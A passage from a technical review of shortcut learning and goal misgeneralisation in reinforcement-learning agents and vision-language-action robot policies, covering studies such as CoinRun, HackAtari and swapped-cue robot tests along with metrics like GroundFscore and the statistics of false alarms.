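The top of the scale is also uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues, who were promoting a proprietary training method, report that an agent trained with it turned back for coins it had passed. This agent still got the coin in only 71.70% of levels, presumably in part because monsters and lava can end a level early. On a scale from 55.50% to 71.70%, the standard agent's 59.13% is less than a quarter of the way up.

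A low score for coins doesn't show what the agent follows instead. The rules "move right" and "go to the wall" lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels. Armstrong and colleagues show an agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it, which fits either rule. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

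During training, the system's critic learns to predict future reward and helps to train the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference to its estimates. A tester who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly concluded that its goal was to reach the wall.

### How consistent the correlation has to be

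CoinRun also gives some idea of how many exceptions it takes to prevent a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on different mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with randomly placed coins. Randomising the coin's position in 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin, and randomising it in more levels reduced this further.

This is surprising given how little reward was at stake. If an agent that always runs right picks up about 55% of randomly placed coins by accident, as the random agent did, it misses about 45% of the coins in 2% of the levels. It would then lose only 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9% of the available reward by ignoring the coin. Shah and colleagues also found that agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in just the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level.

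In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a weaker correlation was enough to sustain the shortcut. A mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and an agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but they still used the location as a guide until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that heading for the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese.

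A single threshold seems unlikely to suit all policies, because the penalty for an exception depends on the task. Results from robotics also show that policies can differ widely even when trained on the same perfectly correlated data.

### Crossed cues in robot policies

Gerigk and colleagues ran their swapped-cue test, in which the instruction belongs to one task and the visual cue to the other, in three versions:

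- In a simulated kitchen-style benchmark, the robot picks up one of two bowls, and the camera angle differs between the tasks. A trial counts towards the shortcut rate if the gripper is nearer the wrong bowl when it first closes.
- In a second simulator, the robot puts a cube on a mat to the left or right. The background is brown for left and white for right in training.
- On a physical robot, the task is to place a cup on the left or right. Training pairs a purple cup with left and a green cup with right. A harder version adds a blue towel behind the purple cup.

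The table gives results for some of the policies. SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 or π0.5, and SmolVLA-V1 is a variant built on an earlier vision-language model.

| Cue | Policy | Success with training cue | Success with swapped cue | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| Camera angle | π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| Camera angle | SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
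| Camera angle | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Background colour | π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Background colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Background colour | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Cup colour (physical) | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour (physical) | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour and towel (physical) | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Cup colour and towel (physical) | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |

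The result for π0 is hard to explain as incompetence, because with the cues swapped it attempted the task that the cue indicated, rather than the one it was instructed to do, in 99% or 100% of trials. The simulated results are averages over three training runs. The physical results come from one training run and 40 swapped trials for each row, so small differences between those rows mean little.

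SmolVLA would look almost as bad as π0 on success rate alone and perfect on shortcut rate alone, so the two rates should be reported together. When the researchers swapped the background colour, its success rate fell from 98% to 5%, but it never reached for the cube with the arm that the background indicated. Its actions clearly depended on the background, which is irrelevant to the task. However, it apparently failed because the setting was unfamiliar, not because it used the background to decide which task to do.

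All the policies in each test trained on the same demonstrations. SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 also have the same design apart from the vision-language model, yet their shortcut rates for background colour were 0% and 100%, respectively. The data alone therefore can't determine whether a shortcut forms, and the choice of base model matters. However, better general performance doesn't seem to protect against shortcuts. Another variant used the base model with the highest average benchmark scores and still had a low success rate and a high shortcut rate.

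Gerigk and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut, and their results support two warnings from the previous section. The first concerns probes. Their method trains a small classifier to guess the task from the visual features while training the visual part of the policy to make guessing difficult. For the camera-angle cue, π0's shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0% and its success with swapped cues rose from 0% to 48%. But new probes could still read the task from the visual features afterwards, so the information was still there even though the policy no longer acted on it. (The method was less reliable for π0.5, where one of three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%.)

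The other warning comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers penalised the policies for attending to the image. By an internal measure, language then accounted for more than 90% of the influence on which task the policies represented, yet π0 still followed the cue in 68% of swapped trials and π0.5 in 79%.

Running a robot hundreds of times is slow, so the researchers looked for a measure that only needs the policy's internal response to the first camera image. They first record its average internal state for the two training combinations. For a swapped case, one of these has the same task and the other has the same cue. The *action margin* is

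m = (distance to the same-task state − distance to the same-cue state) / (distance between the two states).

If the policy's internal state is 2 away from the state with the same cue and 8 away from the other, and those two states are 10 apart, the margin m is 0.6. A positive margin means the internal state is closer to the one with the same cue. Across 21 combinations of policy and camera difference, the margin had a strong rank correlation with the shortcut rate (Kendall's τ = 0.83). It could be useful for screening policies, but the tester still has to know the cue and have images of both versions of it.

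### Why a policy must also change its actions

A tester who suspects a cue can make a *preserving edit*, a change that should not affect the correct action, such as placing an extra object away from the robot's path. If the policy's action changes, the policy relies on something irrelevant. If the action stays the same, the policy may be ignoring only the extra object or all of its camera input. A robot that always repeats one movement would pass every such test, so the tester also needs *changing edits*, which alter the correct action in a known way, such as asking for a different object.

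In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to put one of six objects into one of three containers. When they put a distracting object near the robot's wrist camera, the policy reached for it in 68% of trials. A version without the wrist camera did so in only 12% of trials, because it could see less. That version also chose the requested object in only 48% of trials, compared with 88% for the original, and its overall task success was 26% instead of 42%.

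The same researchers tested whether π0.5 detects that it has failed to grasp an object. The policy lifted its arm after 94% of successful grasps, which is correct, but also after 82% of grasps that closed on nothing. A test with only successful grasps would have given it a high score.

Deciding which edits leave the correct action unchanged requires knowledge of the task. An extra cup at the edge of the table shouldn't matter, but a cup between the gripper and its target should, because the robot has to go round it. Liu, Sima and colleagues used an image-generation model to add distractors to training images, and rejected any edit that hid the target or implied a new collision. Training with these images raised success from 42% to 52%. When they placed the distractors at random, including on the robot's path, and kept the original actions as the training target, success fell from 42% to 40%.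 The intervals around these figures are wide, but the direction of the difference makes sense, because some of the randomly edited images would have taught the robot to move through objects.

Sometimes even the experimenters don't know which response is correct. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents were trained to reach a yellow line. When they then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so colour influenced them more than shape. But the training reward doesn't determine which of the two they should prefer, and Langosco and colleagues call choosing the gem a misgeneralised goal only if the designer wanted lines.

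### Scoring both kinds of edit

Liu, Sima and colleagues combine preserving and changing edits in a score called GroundFscore. They compute it separately for visual cues, language and the robot's own movement:

| | Preserving edit | Changing edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Vision** | Add an object away from the path | Move the target |
| **Language** | Rephrase the instruction | Name another object |
| **Movement** | Approach the same position differently | Replace a successful grasp with an empty one |

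Let o be the original input, e(o) the edited input and π(o) the action that the policy chooses. The first step is the *spurious response* R, which measures how much the action changes under preserving edits, relative to the size of the correct action a*:

R = average of ‖π(e(o)) − π(o)‖ / ‖a*‖.

The second is the *causal sensitivity* S. Each changing edit should alter the action by a known amount Δa*, which the researchers get by comparing two expert recordings that start from the same state. S is the share of this change that the policy makes:

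S = average of ⟨π(e(o)) − π(o), Δa*⟩ / ‖Δa*‖².

The angle brackets mean that only movement in the required direction counts. Both numbers are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the final score is the harmonic mean of S and 1 − R:

GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

Suppose the correct action is to move the gripper 10 cm to the right, and the policy does so. After the tester adds an irrelevant object, it moves only 8 cm, so R = 2/10 = 0.2. The tester then names an object that is 10 cm to the left, which calls for a change of 20 cm. The policy moves 2 cm to the left, a change of 12 cm, so S = 12/20 = 0.6. The score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / 1.4 ≈ 0.69. An ordinary average would give a similar result here, but not for policies that fail one half of the test:

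| Policy | R | S | Ordinary average of S and 1 − R | GF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Never changes its action | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Makes every required change but also reacts fully to irrelevant edits | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the formula for S, the policy in the example would still score 1 if it moved the required 20 cm to the left and also 15 cm forwards, although the gripper would miss the object. Each prediction also covers only about one second of movement. S can therefore show that a policy turned towards the right object, but not whether it would have picked it up.

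Computing GroundFscore doesn't require running the robot. The researchers used 100 recorded situations and checked the score against physical trials in which they tried to provoke the same kinds of failure. They compared 36 trained policies, from 12 versions of the training procedure with three runs each. The rank correlation between GroundFscore and avoiding these failures was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.86. For ordinary task success it was 0.31, with an interval that included zero. Each half of the score did worse alone, with 0.44 for stability under preserving edits and 0.38 for sensitivity to changing edits. Stability alone also ranked the policy without a wrist camera above the original.

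These figures are encouraging but come from one robot, one task and closely related policies. Many of the 12 training procedures differed in whether they included data designed to prevent the three failures that the score measures, so a clear correlation was more likely than it would be for arbitrary policies. The correlation also doesn't show that the score would predict failures caused by a cue that none of the edits changed.

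The most useful result from this score may be that more demonstrations of the same kind improved the policy's performance but left most of its reliance on these cues in place. When Liu, Sima and colleagues increased the number of ordinary demonstrations from 125 to 1,000, success rose from 30% to 48%. The average GroundFscore rose only from 0.21 to 0.25, and the robot still reached for the distractor in 66% of trials, down from 74%.

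### Clean, preserving and breaking instructions

*Beyond Appearance Shifts* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole attempts at a task. The robot receives three instructions in the same scene. The "clean" instruction might be to put the milk in the basket. The "preserving" instruction rewords it, and the "breaking" instruction replaces the milk with the orange juice. Other breaking instructions change the destination, the position of one object relative to another, or the order of two steps.

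The researchers tested π0.5 on four such object swaps, with 200 trials each. After the instruction changed, the robot completed the new task in 2.3% of trials, the old one in 89.0%, and neither in the remaining 8.8%. The policy could move objects to the basket, but the new instruction almost never changed which object it moved.

Their main measure for breaking instructions counts only how often the robot completes the old task, and lower is better. Like a test with only preserving edits, this can mislead, because a robot that had stopped working would also score a perfect 0%. One of the methods they compared scored 0% on the milk task but succeeded in only 44% of trials with the clean instruction and 43% with the preserving one, whereas most of the other methods succeeded in over 90%.

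The count of new tasks completed is more informative. The researchers' own method, which adds a small learned correction to each of π0.5's actions, reduced completion of the old task to 0% and raised completion of the new one to 68.5%. In the remaining 31.5% of trials, the robot did neither. When the researchers added random corrections of the same size as a control, the robot still did the old task in 88.5% of trials. The improvement therefore came from the content of the learned correction, not merely from disturbing the robot.

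A policy can read a breaking instruction and still fail to follow it. When the instruction changed from butter to cream cheese, the corrected policy still fetched the butter in 56.5% of trials. Liu, You and colleagues think the policy may have confused the two objects, which are similar in appearance and in meaning. A policy that confuses the objects will fail in the same way as one that doesn't read the instruction, so a changing edit works best when the tester knows that the policy can recognise both objects.

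Liu, Sima and colleagues ran a similar test in which only the verb changed. They chose pairs of tasks that use the same object, such as pressing a stapler and moving it, then set up the scene for one task and gave the instruction for the other. The fine-tuned π0.5 followed the instruction in 36% of 100 trials and did the task that matched the scene in 52%. An expert program could do both tasks from the same starting position, so the instructed task was possible. The link between scene and task came from ordinary training demonstrations rather than a planted cue.

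### What planted cues cannot show

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the shortcut in the training data. This is a major advantage because they know what the policy could have learned and can check whether a test detects it. But the results show only that a certain kind of network can acquire a certain kind of shortcut. To find out whether a finished policy has one, a tester must run the test on that policy.

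Results for one cue are also weak evidence about another. In Gerigk and colleagues' experiments, one variant of SmolVLA had an average shortcut rate of 17% for the camera angle and 100% for the background colour. On the physical robot, adding a towel to the coloured cup raised SmolVLA-V1's shortcut rate from 17.5% to 100%. A policy that resists a planted cue may still follow a more conspicuous one that the tester hasn't thought of. All of these tests used only two tasks, with cues that predicted the task perfectly in training. Natural cues are often less consistent, and a policy may have learned hundreds of tasks.

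Natural cues can also overlap, and changing them one at a time may then fail to reveal that the agent uses any of them. Suppose that in a T-maze the floor, a lamp and the pill all indicate the same side during training, and the agent goes to whichever side at least two of them indicate. If the tester changes only the floor or only the lamp, two of the three still indicate the pill's side, so the agent still goes there. Both the floor and the lamp would appear to have no influence, but if the tester changes them together, the agent goes to the side without the pill.

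The tester can find this out by trying combinations of cues, but each additional cue at least doubles the number of combinations. In this example, moving only the pill would reveal a problem, because the agent would go to the side where the pill used to be, but it would not show which other features had outweighed the pill. Researchers who test released policies, where nobody has planted a cue, face this problem from the start.

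## Tests in altered environments when the cue is not known in advance

A tester who doesn't know which cue a policy follows can still change its surroundings and see whether it fails, but a failure is hard to interpret. Suppose a delivery robot reaches its goal in 90% of trials, but in only 40% after the owner repaints the walls and rearranges the furniture. The robot may have been steering by wall colour. But the new furniture may also have made the routes harder for any robot, or the new images may be too unlike the training images for the network's output to be reliable.

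Further tests can help separate these explanations. If the task has become harder, people and newly trained policies should struggle too. If the images are merely unfamiliar, equally unusual changes that leave the suspected cue intact should reduce performance by a similar amount. If the robot follows a shortcut, it should make the mistake that the shortcut implies, such as turning towards a blue wall even when the goal is elsewhere.

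### Changes that make a game easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) test agents on simplifications, changes that should leave a game no harder for people. They do this to try to rule out the possibility that agents fail because the task has become harder. They use an enlarged version of HackAtari, the collection of modified Atari games that revealed the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle, with at least 224 variations of at least 33 games. The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers change values in the console's memory while the game runs.

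In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. To break this link, the researchers found the memory cell that controls the ball's horizontal speed. While this value was positive, meaning the ball was travelling towards the agent, they kept resetting the opponent's height to its previous value. The opponent therefore stood still after returning the ball and moved again once the agent had hit it. This shouldn't make the opponent harder to beat.

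The researchers tested six types of deep reinforcement learning agent, all trained only on the original games. The paper says in one place that the main comparison used 30 variations and in another that it used 32, but its full list has 32, across 17 games. The researchers also recruited 128 people (134 according to another passage) to play 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15.

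People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the six agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of them, and the others did worse. The table compares IMPALA and PPO, another widely used agent, with people:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
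| Kangaroo: enemies removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: player and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues first subtract the score of an agent that acts at random:

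change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|.

A random agent scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's lead over it shrinks by 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6, while people's lead grows by 55%, from 5.4 to 8.4. These percentages don't show that people played badly in both versions, losing by about 15 points in the original and 12 in the altered one. PPO fell from far above their level to slightly below it.

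Two other results make a shortcut the most likely explanation in Pong. In their earlier study, Delfosse and colleagues trained some PPO agents directly on the version with the static opponent. These agents scored 18.1, while agents trained on the original game scored −12.6 in the same version, so the altered game was not too hard for this kind of network. In the newer study, two PPO agents received simplified images showing mainly the objects, and their scores fell only from 18 and 19 to 12. The static opponent was new to them as well, so novelty alone does not explain why ordinary PPO agents did so much worse. However, the type of input may also affect how well a network handles novelty.

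The human study is weaker evidence for some of the other games. People always played the variation last, so practice may have raised their scores on it. Each game had only about nine players, and small increases such as the one in Space Invaders are well within the margin of error. Scores fell in Ms. Pac-Man and in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also increases the reward for robbing a bank. Blüml and colleagues count both changes as simplifications, even though they define a simplification as a change that doesn't lower people's scores. Five of the six main types of agent were tested on the modified Bank Heist, and all five scored zero, which is little evidence of shortcuts if the variation made the game more dangerous.

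### Why "easy for people" does not rule out unfamiliarity

A change that is trivial for a person can still give a network input unlike anything in its training. In Boxing, the player's colour was always the same during training, so the agent could not have used it to decide when to punch. The agent may have used the colour to find its own boxer, which would be reliance on an irrelevant feature. But PPO received its images in greyscale, at 84 × 84 pixels. A person can easily see a red boxer on the game's green background, but the boxer could almost vanish in greyscale if the two colours are similar in brightness. An agent whose input showed the objects as plain masks, without their colours, scored 96 both before and after the change.

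In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. The problem with this test is different: removing the monkeys made the climb to the joey safe, but it also removed a source of points. Blüml and colleagues note that the agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. Punching monkeys earned reward in training, so the monkeys were a relevant cue. Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO for 10 million frames on a version without enemies, and it still scored zero. This version was easy for people, who scored 12,200 after practising only on the original.

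In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and an agent may have learned to wait whenever a car is in its way. If the cars never move, that agent will wait forever. Waiting was correct in training, and the car is relevant to the decision, so this failure would come from a rule that doesn't cover the new situation.

An unfamiliar change can raise an agent's score as well as lower it. Stopping the flying enemies in Star Gunner raised IMPALA's score from 166,881 to 878,106. The size of the visible change is also a poor guide to its effect. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel cut the score of DQN, an older type of agent, from 4,173 to 1,314, while PPO's score rose slightly.

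A tester can try to measure the effect of novelty with a control. In Pong, the tester could give the opponent's paddle an odd shape while it keeps following the ball. An agent that plays well against the odd paddle but badly against the static one probably relies on the paddle's movement. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can say exactly when two changes are equally unusual for a network. The agent's mistakes may be more informative, since a shortcut should produce mistakes that follow a pattern.

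### Robots that perform the wrong task

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many separate datasets. In a simulator, they told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge dataset. All three consistently picked up a coke can instead, a task that occurs only in another dataset, RT-1.

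If the images were simply unfamiliar, a policy would be more likely to miss the spoon or move aimlessly than to perform a different training task. The result therefore suggests that something in the scene, rather than the instruction, determined which task the policies performed. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the cue, which could be the camera angle, the background or something else.

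They attribute such shortcuts to two properties of the training data: low diversity within each dataset, and fragmentation, meaning that the datasets have little in common. Suppose two datasets of equal size share no camera viewpoints and no object positions, and that viewpoint and position are independent within each one. The viewpoint v then reveals which dataset a recording comes from, and therefore which set of positions is possible. This is worth exactly one bit of information about the position u, so I(u; v) = 1. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average of the two entropies:

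2I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within both datasets. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one position, C = 0 and the ratio is 1, so the viewpoint gives away the exact position. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common positions, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, C = 8, and the ratio is 1/3.

The viewpoint still carries one bit about the position, and the ratio is lower only because its denominator has grown. A policy could still use the viewpoint to decide between the two sets of positions, but it would need another cue to choose a position within the set.

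Overlap between the datasets can weaken the correlation itself. Let K measure the overlap, from 0 if the datasets share no values to 4 if they share all of them. The ratio is then at most

1 − C / (C + 4 − K).

With C = 8, this upper limit is 1/3 without overlap, 0.2 if half of each dataset consists of shared viewpoints and half of shared positions (K = 2), and 0 with complete overlap.

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in simulation by pairing each of two ranges of viewpoints with a different set of object positions, then evaluating the policies on the opposite pairings. Widening each range of viewpoints, or moving the ranges closer together, reduced the shortcut in all three policies. More object positions also helped, except for a policy that received no written instructions. However, adding viewpoints worsened the shortcut when each task had its own viewpoint, because the viewpoint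 then identified the task. Increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 in this way reduced one policy's success on new pairings to zero.

On a physical robot, they fine-tuned the VLA policy π0 on two objects, each filmed from only one viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints:

| Training data | Degree of shortcut learning, as judged by people | Success with swapped viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
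| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object improved the results even though each original object still appeared from only one viewpoint in training. Some of the improvement may have come from the additional demonstrations. A control with extra recordings of the original two objects could measure that effect. The experiments show that fragmented data can cause this kind of shortcut, but its role in the coke can case is an inference, because nobody retrained those three policies on less fragmented data.

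### Moving the object named in the instruction

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in identifying what controls the mistake. They tested six VLA policies on tasks that required picking up a named object, and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the requested object's old location in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the old location in 121 of 200 trials and on the moved object in 42.

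This test couldn't show whether the scene or the instruction led the policies to a memorized location, because both were associated with the same place. The researchers therefore restored the original scene and asked for a different object in it. A policy that follows the scene should go to the location of the scene's usual task. A policy that associates the instruction with a location should go to where the requested object stood in the training demonstrations for that object. A policy that looks for the object should go to where the object is now.

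| Policy | Trials | Location of the scene's usual task | Requested object's training location | Requested object's current location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

In the remaining trials, the gripper closed elsewhere. All six policies failed to find the object, but three mostly followed the scene, while the other three mostly went to a location tied to the instruction. In an earlier section, Xu, Zhu and colleagues attributed π0's failures on similar tests to visual shortcuts. These trials complicate that explanation, because π0 responded to the new instruction but went to a memorized location.

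Zhang and colleagues then tested whether π0.5 could locate the moved object at all. The instruction can affect the policy's actions either by changing how the network processes the image or by influencing the action directly. The researchers blocked each route separately in 200 trials with moved objects. They used a stricter count that excluded trials in which the moved object happened to stand at another task's usual location. With neither route blocked, π0.5 reached the object in 29 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their original places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 trials.

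This is good evidence that unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation. The rearranged scene was equally unfamiliar in every condition, yet removing one influence of the instruction more than doubled the number of correct reaches. The researchers also developed a method that strengthens the image route and suppresses the direct one. It raised π0.5's success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% on a group of ten tasks without retraining, so the policy already had some of the skills it needed.

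The same behaviour can have different causes in different policies, or even for different objects in the same policy. Neither block led π0 to reach a moved object under the stricter count. For barbecue sauce, π0.5 showed little sign of linking the name to the right object, and neither strengthening the image route nor suppressing the direct one helped.

The result also depends on how far the object is moved. In a separate set of tasks, π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20–30 cm, and 24% of those that had moved further. A tester who tried only small moves might conclude that it always looks for the object. A policy can also reach the object and still fail the task. In one group of tasks with moved objects, SmolVLA went to the correct target in 88.8% of trials but completed none of them, and a tester might mistake this failure for reliance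 on a shortcut.

### Navigation agents

The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man is a simple test of navigation. In the earlier HackAtari study, PPO's score fell from 2,312 to 456 in an unfamiliar maze, but an agent trained on the variation scored 2,228. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the original agent followed a memorized pattern instead of learning to navigate. People's scores rose in that study, which had as few as three players per game. In the larger study, people lost 37% of their score above random play, and PPO lost 98%. The new maze may therefore be somewhat harder, but that hardly explains the size of PPO's loss.

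Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, investigated why agents that follow written directions through buildings do worse in buildings they haven't seen. They changed which buildings were used for training and testing, and replaced the agents' image features. They traced the problem mainly to low-level visual appearance, not to the language or the layout of the routes. Agents given more abstract information about the contents of the scene had a smaller performance gap between familiar and new buildings. These tests don't identify which colours or textures a particular agent relies on.

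In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2022) examined how navigation agents use words and objects by removing or masking them. Indoor agents used both object words, such as "sofa", and direction words, such as "left". Outdoor agents relied heavily on direction words and made poor use of object words. An agent's failure to use landmarks could go unnoticed on routes where the directions are enough.

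Like other changes, masking words makes an instruction unusual, which may itself lower performance. Suppose an agent completes 60% of routes normally, 45% with the object words masked, and 55% with equally many random words masked. About 5 points of the 15-point loss may then come from damaging the instruction, and the other 10 from removing the object words in particular. Replacing an object word such as "sofa" with the name of another visible landmark would be more informative, since an agent that uses the word should then take a different route.

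### Finding candidate cues

After a policy fails in a changed environment, the tester still needs to find out which feature was responsible. The policy's mistakes can narrow the search. The mistake with the coke can suggests that the policy relies on something the test scene shares with the RT-1 recordings, and a gripper that closes on an empty patch of table suggests that it relies on a remembered location. The training data can also provide candidates. Xing and colleagues convert images from different datasets to lists of numbers and measure the distances between them. The distances show how separate the datasets are, but a person still has to look at the images to see whether they differ in camera, lighting or furniture.

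A tester who has few clues about which cue a policy relies on can try many changes to the environment. HackAtari can change colours, speeds and layouts or remove objects, and it includes a script that swaps colours at random. Even a large set of changes can only test features that someone can manipulate, which in these games often requires knowing which memory cell controls them.

Testing features in groups can shorten the search. Suppose the robot in the repainted building fails when 64 features change together, and only one of them is responsible. The tester restores 32 of the features. If the robot recovers, the responsible feature is among those 32, and otherwise it is among the rest. Halving the remaining group each time identifies the feature in six rounds. The method can fail if the policy uses several overlapping cues, because restoring any one of them may be enough for the robot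 to recover.

Image-generation models can produce changes that would be slow to arrange by hand. To improve training data, Xing and colleagues used one to create new camera viewpoints and used other software to swap objects between scenes. A tester could use the same changes to look for shortcuts, and a language model could suggest features to change. Generated images may contain blurred edges or other artefacts, so a useful control is to pass an image through the generator without asking for any change. If the policy fails on that image too, the generator may be causing the failure.

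### False alarms

The more cues a tester tries, the more often chance alone will produce an apparent effect. At the usual 5% significance level, 32 independent tests of changes with no real effect would give 1.6 false alarms on average. The probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

In the HackAtari results, for example, PPO's average score in Star Gunner fell from 29,288 to 15,781 when the mountains were removed. But the 95% intervals are wide and overlap (15,737 to 42,162 with the mountains and 8,693 to 23,206 without them), so a tester who picked this drop from a long list might be mistaking chance variation for a real effect.

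One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 changes, each test would need a p-value below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but makes real effects harder to detect unless the tester runs many more trials.

Alternatively, the tester can use the sweep only to choose candidates and then test those again. Suppose 5 of 200 changes affect the policy, and each test detects a real effect 80% of the time. At the 5% level, the sweep finds about 4 real effects and about 10 false ones. If the tester repeats only those 14 tests with fresh trials, about 3 real effects and 0.5 false ones remain. The trials must be new because the largest drops in a sweep are partly due to luck and tend to shrink when repeated.

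Detecting a fall in success from 90% to 70% with this reliability takes about 60 trials per condition, so a sweep of 200 changes needs about 12,000 trials. That is feasible in a simulator but rarely on a physical robot. A drop that recurs when the test is repeated shows that the change affects the policy, but not whether the policy should respond to it.

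## Interventions on history, memory and body state

The tests in the previous section changed the robot's visible surroundings. Many policies also receive earlier camera frames, a longer memory of the task, or readings of the robot's own position, and any of these can contain a shortcut. A tester can change these inputs directly, often without changing the scene.

### Copying the last action

De Haan and colleagues' experiments showed that cloned policies can do worse when they see the expert's previous action, because actions change slowly and the last one predicts the next. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this failure the copycat problem. Their example is a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A rule that repeats the previous action matches the driver at every step except the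 one where the driver switches from brake to throttle. But when the rule controls the car, its own previous action is always "brake", so the car never drives off. This can happen even without a brake light on the dashboard, because a policy can infer the driver's previous action from two consecutive frames.

To test for this problem, Wen and colleagues cloned experts on six simulated robot tasks, giving each clone the last two observations. Each observation contained the robot's joint positions but not its velocities. The researchers then trained a separate small network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, for example, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The clone also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward on tasks where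 this difference was larger. One two-legged robot kept its right knee extended until it fell over, and some clones controlling HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started moving.

If a policy's actions can be predicted from its previous actions, that is only indirect evidence that it relies on them as a shortcut. A robot that has fallen over is also predictable, and so is an imitation policy that has averaged out random variation in the expert's movements. To measure reliance directly, a tester could keep the current observation and replace the earlier one with an observation that implies a different previous action. But the earlier observation also shows how fast the robot is moving, so replacing it may change the correct action.

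Removing the history altogether is a poor solution. Clones that received only the current observation could not copy the previous action, but in five of the six tasks they earned less reward on average than clones that received two observations. In HalfCheetah, they averaged −38, compared with 820. Wen and colleagues instead penalised the network for keeping information about the previous action that the current action did not also contain. In Hopper, this penalty alone raised the average reward from 293 to 683, although the error in predicting the expert on held-out demonstrations rose about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095.

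### Cars that stay stopped

A similar failure can occur even when a policy receives no earlier frames. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies for the CARLA driving simulator that received one camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command. In the training data, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary the next moment, so low speed predicts no throttle. The trained policies stopped too often and struggled to start again, which the researchers call the inertia problem.

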